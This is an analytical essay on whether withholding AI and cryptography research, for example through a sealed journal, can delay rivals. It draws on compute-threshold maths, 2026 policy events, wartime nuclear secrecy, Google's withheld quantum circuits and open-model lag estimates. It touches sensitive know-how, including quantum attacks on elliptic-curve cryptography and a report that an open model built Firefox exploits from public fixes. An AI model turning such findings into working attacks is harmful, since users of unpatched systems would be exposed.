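Limits on computing power weaken as methods improve. MIRI's team cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. An H100 can perform up to 990 trillion operations a second. If 16 of them ran at half that speed, they could match a model trained at today's $10^{24}$ limit after

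$$\frac{10^{24}}{3^n \times 16 \times 0.5 \times 990 \times 10^{12}} \text{ seconds}$$

where $n$ is the number of years of further progress.

| Years of progress | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^{24}$ | 4 years |
| 1 | $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ | 16 months |
| 2 | $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 5 months |
| 4 | $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ | 18 days |

After four years, an unmonitored group could do in under three weeks what would have taken it four years at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered consumer computers, which MIRI's team thinks would be wrong even if it were possible. A single discovery can also speed up progress suddenly. The team cites an estimate that the Transformer cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of normal progress.

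This is the best argument for restricting research as well as chips. But the threefold estimate comes from a period when researchers published freely and had more computing power every year. If they need large experiments to find better methods, limits on computing clusters would slow the improvement too. A government might then get some of the benefit of restricting research without controlling publication, though nobody knows how much.

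### Where governments stood in late 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". In the passage that Willison quotes, they asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance methods for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They did not call for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They also did not mention publication in their request, but the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #78* points out that any joint slowdown would need a way to verify compliance.

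In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord. According to press reports, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. None of these reported commitments restricts what a company may publish.

The United States and China also agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026), while China's State Council still calls it AI. Before a November meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aims were to avoid misunderstandings, share good practice in testing models, keep human judgment in control and warn each other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Talks about testing could eventually lead to talks about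 dangerous results, but that is a long way from the joint research controls in MIRI's draft.

Congress may do more after the November elections, which gave the Democrats large majorities. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks a strong AI bill could pass but Trump would probably veto it, and the Democrats are well short of the votes to override him. Wiblin sees better prospects for rules against the theft of model weights, tighter chip export controls, whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reporting. These measures would give officials more information about AI companies but no control over papers.

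The closest any government has come to Grace's idea was on 2 December 2026, when the NSA and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had privately told them about discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. They didn't say what the discoveries were. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", although the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to new encryption. An official declined to name the companies, according to the Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

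The companies apparently cooperated voluntarily, so no court had to decide whether the government could silence them. But the officials asked the public to trust their claims without proof, whereas Google's team published a proof about its quantum circuits. In its guidance, the NSA also told operators to remove several encryption methods without saying that anyone had broken them. Since the government had never approved those methods for such systems, readers couldn't tell whether the list reflected the secret discoveries or just repeated old policy.

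They also couldn't compare the secret discoveries with one that Anthropic had published that week. Anthropic's finding slightly lowered confidence in structured lattices, a type of mathematics behind some of the new encryption. Anthropic had shown the result to the government and outside cryptographers before publishing, and an official said the NSA's warning concerned something else. The NSA left its lattice-based standards unchanged. Owners of computer systems could at least follow the NSA's advice without knowing the secret, because replacement encryption already existed. A government that announced that a dangerous training method existed would have no such replacement to recommend.

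## How long a withheld result stays out of others' reach

A withheld result stays secret only until somebody else finds it, steals it or works it out. Soon after OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, the Partnership on AI and OpenAI invited researchers to a dinner where they played the review panel of an imaginary company. In *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley describe the discussion and warn that a decision not to publish may delay similar work by only "a few months or years". They suggest asking what protections people could put in place in that time. A few months is long enough for a company to add a filter to its website, but not to replace the world's encryption, which takes years.

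### Noticing a silence

In April 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had studied fission before the war, wrote to Stalin that recent physics journals from the United States, Britain and Germany contained nothing about fission. He concluded, correctly, that physicists in those countries were working on it in secret, and he urged Stalin to find out whether a uranium bomb was feasible. Pais (1990), in *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, adds that officials had ignored Flerov's earlier letters.

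The lack of published results was easy to notice. During the war, TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because there was so little new research that wasn't secret. It also reported that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship", and that atom-smashing research at the University of California was now secret.

Flerov's famous inference probably wasn't decisive, since it mostly confirmed what the Soviet government had reason to suspect from other sources. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb, said only that Flerov's letter may have played some role. In February 1941 the physicist V.A. Maslov had already written to the defence commissar that a chain reaction looked possible in one type of uranium, judging by recent papers, most of them foreign (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941).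 According to Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, Soviet intelligence reported the British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941. The Wilson Center credits both scientists and spies with prodding Stalin into the small programme he began in the winter of 1942–43.

Silence can also have causes other than secrecy. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's history blog, points out that the Soviet Union's pact with Hitler was reason enough for Americans not to reply to a 1940 paper by Flerov and a colleague. The blog also repeats a claim that the Soviets took the lack of any American reply as a sign of a secret bomb project.

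Justin Drake, a co-author of Google's paper on quantum attacks, expects people to watch for the same sign today. realmscape, in *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits “private”*, quotes him as saying that a blackout in academic publications "would be a tell-tale sign". This is plausible for quantum cryptanalysis, where a handful of teams do most of the work. In AI, nobody would notice one missing paper among a quarter of a million a year. Since the big companies already say little about how they train their models, a new silence on one method wouldn't stand out either. The risk of people noticing is greater if a journal seals every paper on a narrow topic, or if several well-known authors stop publishing at once.

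### What an announcement gives away

Grace's journal would announce that a result exists, which gives outsiders more information than silence would. The best recent test involves two circuits for breaking elliptic curve cryptography that Google's team kept secret in March 2026. Two months later, André Schrottenloher of the French institute Inria published circuits that were nearly as good in one respect and slightly better in another.

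The smaller of the two circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) adds two points on the curve using 1,192 qubits and about 2.4 million Toffoli gates. Google's uses 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million gates. Schrottenloher released his code and tested the circuits on 10,000 random inputs, although his simulation replaces some of the arithmetic with ordinary functions instead of running every gate. Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who found the original improvement, accepts that Schrottenloher has matched it. He congratulates him in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) and says that the key ideas are the same.

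The step that takes the most resources is multiplying one number by another, or by its inverse, in modular arithmetic. Earlier circuits found the inverse through a long series of simple steps and stored extra numbers throughout. Schrottenloher uses one circuit to run the steps and keep a compact record of the choices made, and another to replay the record and build the answer. This saves qubits and avoids several multiplications.

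He took the idea from an earlier paper, which had used it for a different kind of arithmetic. Gidney explains that his own team had published the technique in work on another quantum algorithm four months before the announcement. The team knew that anyone who read its older papers could "put two and two together", and didn't expect the secret to last the year.

It is harder to say how much the announcement helped. Schrottenloher notes that Google's paper made several things explicit, including that its method used the standard form of Shor's algorithm rather than a compressed one and needed only 28 additions. These details ruled out some approaches, and the published qubit and gate counts gave him a target. But he was already an expert on the problem. Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, points out that Schrottenloher had co-written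 another paper on it, with a method that needs few qubits but about a thousand times as many gates. Schrottenloher also added his own new shortcuts.

The timing suggests that the announcement mattered. Gidney found his improvement around the middle of 2025, and nobody else seems to have published an equivalent in the nine or ten months before Google announced it, but someone did within two months of the announcement. This is only one case, though, and the key technique wasn't public either for about half of the earlier period.

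Gidney gives three reasons why such secrets won't last:

- Refusing to share a solution draws attention to the problem. A public competition to design better circuits for the same curve began as a direct result of Google's paper. Because quantum computing is such a small field, he thinks wide attention could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred.
- Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. The student George Dantzig once solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework.
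- A proof tells criminals and spies exactly whom to threaten.

He now thinks that researchers should publish openly. He is probably right about this result, since withholding it gained owners of cryptocurrency only two months and they need years to protect themselves. But his team had already published the main idea, and it announced precise figures. A journal might keep a result out of others' reach for longer if the result's ingredients were not public, especially if the journal announced only the general subject, though the author would then get less credit.

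### Finding it again without a hint

Outsiders sometimes rediscover a withheld result without knowing it exists. Robert Merton argued in 1961 that it is normal in science for several people to make the same discovery independently. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 such cases, of which 179 involved two people or groups and the rest involved three or more.

These figures don't show how often rediscovery happens, because Merton and Barber collected only cases where it had happened. Merton answered that many apparently single discoveries would have been multiple if the first announcement hadn't made other researchers stop. That is believable but hard to check, except when the first discoverer kept quiet.

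GCHQ's secret work on public-key cryptography is one of those exceptions. Outsiders took two to six years to match its three results. GCHQ announced nothing, and hardly anyone outside the intelligence agencies worked on cryptography in the early 1970s. An AI company with a valuable new training method has many more competitors, most of whom are looking for the same thing.

### People and products

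People carry results with them when they change jobs. Britain tried to keep its textile machinery secret by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate, but Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left in 1789 and rebuilt the spinning machines in Rhode Island from memory. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists gossip and job changes among the ways findings spread between AI companies, and mentions researchers who left OpenAI for the French company Mistral. Researchers also move from universities and smaller companies to the largest ones, so the leaders learn from their rivals too.

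Theft can be faster still. Soviet spies delivered details of the plutonium bomb before the Americans had tested it, and stricter control over what the *Physical Review* published would not have stopped them.

A company also reveals something about its research whenever it sells a product. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of the "reasoning" models. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning and that the model did better with more time to think, but it kept the method and the model's full written reasoning secret. DeepSeek published R1 four months later, and other companies released similar models around the same time. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth as much computation as training o1, though its figure for o1 is very speculative.

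Once one company has shown that something works, others put real effort into it. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect, after the barrier that several runners broke soon after Roger Bannister did. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public.

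The o1 case is ambiguous in the same way as Google's circuits, because DeepSeek had a head start. It had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for R1, in February 2024, seven months before anyone outside OpenAI could try o1. The first copies were also worse than their test scores suggested. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that the open models of mid-2026 can do many of the coding tasks that companies pay Anthropic for.

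Rivals can also train their own models on another model's answers, called distillation, without learning its developer's methods. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1 into smaller models, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. A journal could not prevent distillation by sealing the method. The developer would have to keep the model itself from the public, and its staff might still leak information.

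### How far behind other developers are

The most common measure of delay in AI compares the best closed models with the best open ones, whose weights anyone can download. Estimates vary with the test:

- On an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI found that open models trailed by three months on average from January 2023 to October 2025. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found four months.
- Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months.
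- On tests of hacking ability, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a gap of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the details.
- A later entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, dated 16 October 2026, puts the gap in hacking ability at 6 to 7 months.

Epoch AI calculated the four-month figure by taking the best open model on each day and finding the last date when the best closed model was no better, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. The gap grows to six months if the open model must score strictly higher than the closed model it is catching up with.

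AISI gave the models 70 short tasks and several simulated attacks on computer networks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In the simulated attacks, it only matched a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the attacks as weaker evidence because there are few of them, and it warns against drawing conclusions about abilities other than hacking. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly behind the strongest closed American models.

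The true gap may be larger than these figures. Developers of open models seem to tune them more aggressively to public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, which Epoch AI can't include.

None of this evidence measures secrecy alone. A developer may know how a rival trained a model and still lack the chips to copy it. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the developer of GLM, combined. Even a developer that knew the full method would need perhaps three months for the training run, which would account for most of a four-month gap. Distillation and published papers, meanwhile, help rivals catch up without discovering the hidden methods. A technique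 may stay secret for years while rivals make up for it with other techniques.

The figures also measure only how quickly followers caught up in the past. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. People often confuse the two, and a four-month gap measures only the first. AISI similarly says that the speed with which open models matched older systems doesn't predict how soon they will match two closed models in which it saw large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026.

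### A simple model of the delay

A small calculation gives a better idea of what a journal could achieve. Suppose several groups outside the agreement are looking for a withheld result. Each has the same constant chance of finding it at any moment, amounting to $\lambda$ discoveries a year on average, and the groups work independently. With $n$ such groups, the expected wait until one of them finds it is

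$$\text{wait in months} = \frac{12}{n\lambda}$$

Take $\lambda = 0.5$, so that a single group would need two years on average. (The number is invented.)

| Groups outside the agreement | Expected wait | Chance that somebody finds it within a year | Expected wait if an announcement doubles $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 months | 86% | 3 months |
| 3 | 8 months | 78% | 4 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 63% | 6 months |
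| 1 | 24 months | 39% | 12 months |

If one of four outside groups agrees to keep the result secret, the delay grows by two months. A second group's agreement adds four months, and a third's adds twelve. Most of the delay comes from the last holdouts, who are usually the hardest to persuade. Szilárd's group had signed up nearly every laboratory that mattered by April 1939, but Joliot's refusal was enough to end the scheme.

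An announcement that doubles each outside group's rate of discovery shortens the wait as much as doubling the number of outside groups would. Grace's journal would make announcements partly to reward authors for taking part. If those announcements double the rate, they lengthen the wait overall only if they persuade more than half of the outside groups to join. With four groups outside, persuading two would bring the wait back to the original six months.

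The assumptions are generous to a journal in some ways and harsh in others.

Outside groups differ in how quickly they find results. Suppose one finds them at a rate of 1.4 a year and three others at 0.2 each. The expected wait before one of them finds a withheld result is six months. If one of the slower groups joins the arrangement, the wait rises to less than seven months, but if the fastest joins, it rises to 20. A journal should therefore care more about which groups join than about how many.

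The model assumes that a group's chance of success in any given month stays constant. In reality, the chance rises as other people publish work the group can use. If it rises steadily from zero, and one group alone would still need 24 months on average, then the first of two groups to succeed would take about 17 months, and the first of four would take 12. Persuading the last holdout still adds the most time, but the gain is about seven months instead of the twelve it would be if the chance were constant.

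Research groups aren't independent, because they read the same papers and hire one another's staff. A new chip or a published idea may put the result within reach of all of them at once, and then persuading most of them to withhold it achieves little.

If $m$ groups know the secret and each leaks it at a rate of $\mu$ a year, while $n$ groups outside each rediscover it at a rate of $\lambda$ a year, the average wait is $12/(n\lambda + m\mu)$ months. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.1$, a secret shared by one discoverer and three recruits, with one group still outside, lasts about 13 months, compared with 24 if no member leaked. If that group joins as well, the secret lasts 24 months, but without leaks it would last for ever.

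The formula gives the time until the first outsider has the result. A company that rediscovers a training method will probably keep it to itself, so the other developers still won't have it. If the concern is one careless developer, the relevant rate is that developer's own, which would be once in two years here, unless the others publish or leak the result.

Gidney's guess about attention shows how badly the model can fail. If a hundred times as many people meant a hundred times the rate, a six-month wait would shrink to two days, but most newcomers to a difficult subject contribute very little at first.

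### Why the field may carry on regardless

A paper can stay secret for years without slowing the field much, because developers have other ways to improve their models. They can buy more chips, collect more or better data, or use a different method that is nearly as good. Schrottenloher's two approaches to the same curve, one saving qubits and the other saving gates, are substitutes of this kind.

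Suppose a withheld method would halve the cost of training. If computing needs fall threefold each year, as in the estimate that MIRI's team cites, other improvements make up for the missing factor of two in

$$12 \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 3} \approx 7.6 \text{ months}$$

So even if nobody ever rediscovered the method, the field would be less than eight months behind. A company that doubled its spending on chips would catch up sooner. The calculation fails for a result that many later ones depend on, such as the Transformer. Without it, researchers would also have lacked most of the improvements that others have since built on it.

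It also treats the saving as a fixed number, but some methods save more in larger training runs. Epoch AI gives the Transformer as an example. No single figure, such as the sevenfold saving that MIRI's team cites, can therefore be right for every size of model. Suppose a method saves a tenth of the cost in a small experiment and nine tenths in a run a thousand times larger. A university group could test it at the small scale, find the gain disappointing and move on.

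A method that helps only at large scale is of little use to small developers, so a journal achieves little by withholding it from them. The big companies would benefit most from the paper, and they are also the most likely to find the method without it, because they can afford the experiments. Epoch AI reports that AI companies use most of their computing for experiments rather than final training runs. But if only four or five companies in the world can run the necessary tests, a journal has few groups to persuade, which makes the table above more encouraging. A journal could probably delay results that need large experiments longer than any others.

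Epoch AI expects computing power to matter more than copied ideas. It doubts that better methods and imitation can make up for having a tenth of the computing power, though it calls its evidence limited and doesn't rule out a breakthrough. DeepSeek has developed several efficient algorithms, partly because it has fewer chips. If Epoch AI is right, publishing or withholding a capabilities paper affects weak developers' ability to catch up less than people on both sides of the argument tend to assume.

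### When AI systems do the searching

All these estimates assume people do the research. If AI systems do more of it, the rate of rediscovery should rise. Quadrupling $\lambda$ to two discoveries a year per group would cut the expected wait to six months with one outside group and six or seven weeks with four.

The closest evidence so far comes from computer security. When the maker of an open-source program keeps the details of a flaw private, anyone can still read the fix. On 29 October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had built working attacks from security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but hadn't yet reached users. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Withholding the details therefore protected users for very little time against anyone who could download the model.

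Rediscovering a training method is harder than working out an attack from a security fix. The fix shows which lines of the program were wrong, and a test shows whether the attack works. Mathematical results can also be tested, since a computer can check a formal proof. If a journal announced that somebody had settled a well-known conjecture but sealed the proof, OpenAI could ask the model behind its 722 manuscripts to try to settle it too.

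An announcement like Google's could also guide an automated search, because an AI system could generate thousands of circuits and test each one against the published limits. The more precise and checkable a sealed journal's claims were, the easier they would be to use in this way. A claim about training is safer to announce, at least for now, because every attempt to reproduce the result needs a training run. AI systems can propose ideas much faster than anyone can test them on large models, so the supply of chips would limit the speed of the search.

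AI would not speed up everyone's research equally. Epoch AI pointed out in April 2026 that the leading companies can run more copies of the best models on their own research than their rivals can. It thought this benefit was noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected it to become decisive within a few years. In that case, the leading companies would quickly rediscover one another's secrets while smaller developers fell further behind, so withholding a paper would mostly affect the people least able to build dangerous systems.

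Faster research also changes how useful a delay is. If research runs four times as fast, two months of delay covers as much progress as eight months did before. Two months might be enough for people using AI to study a new kind of model, but it would be too short for legislatures, standards bodies and owners of old computer systems, whose work would still take about as long as it does now.
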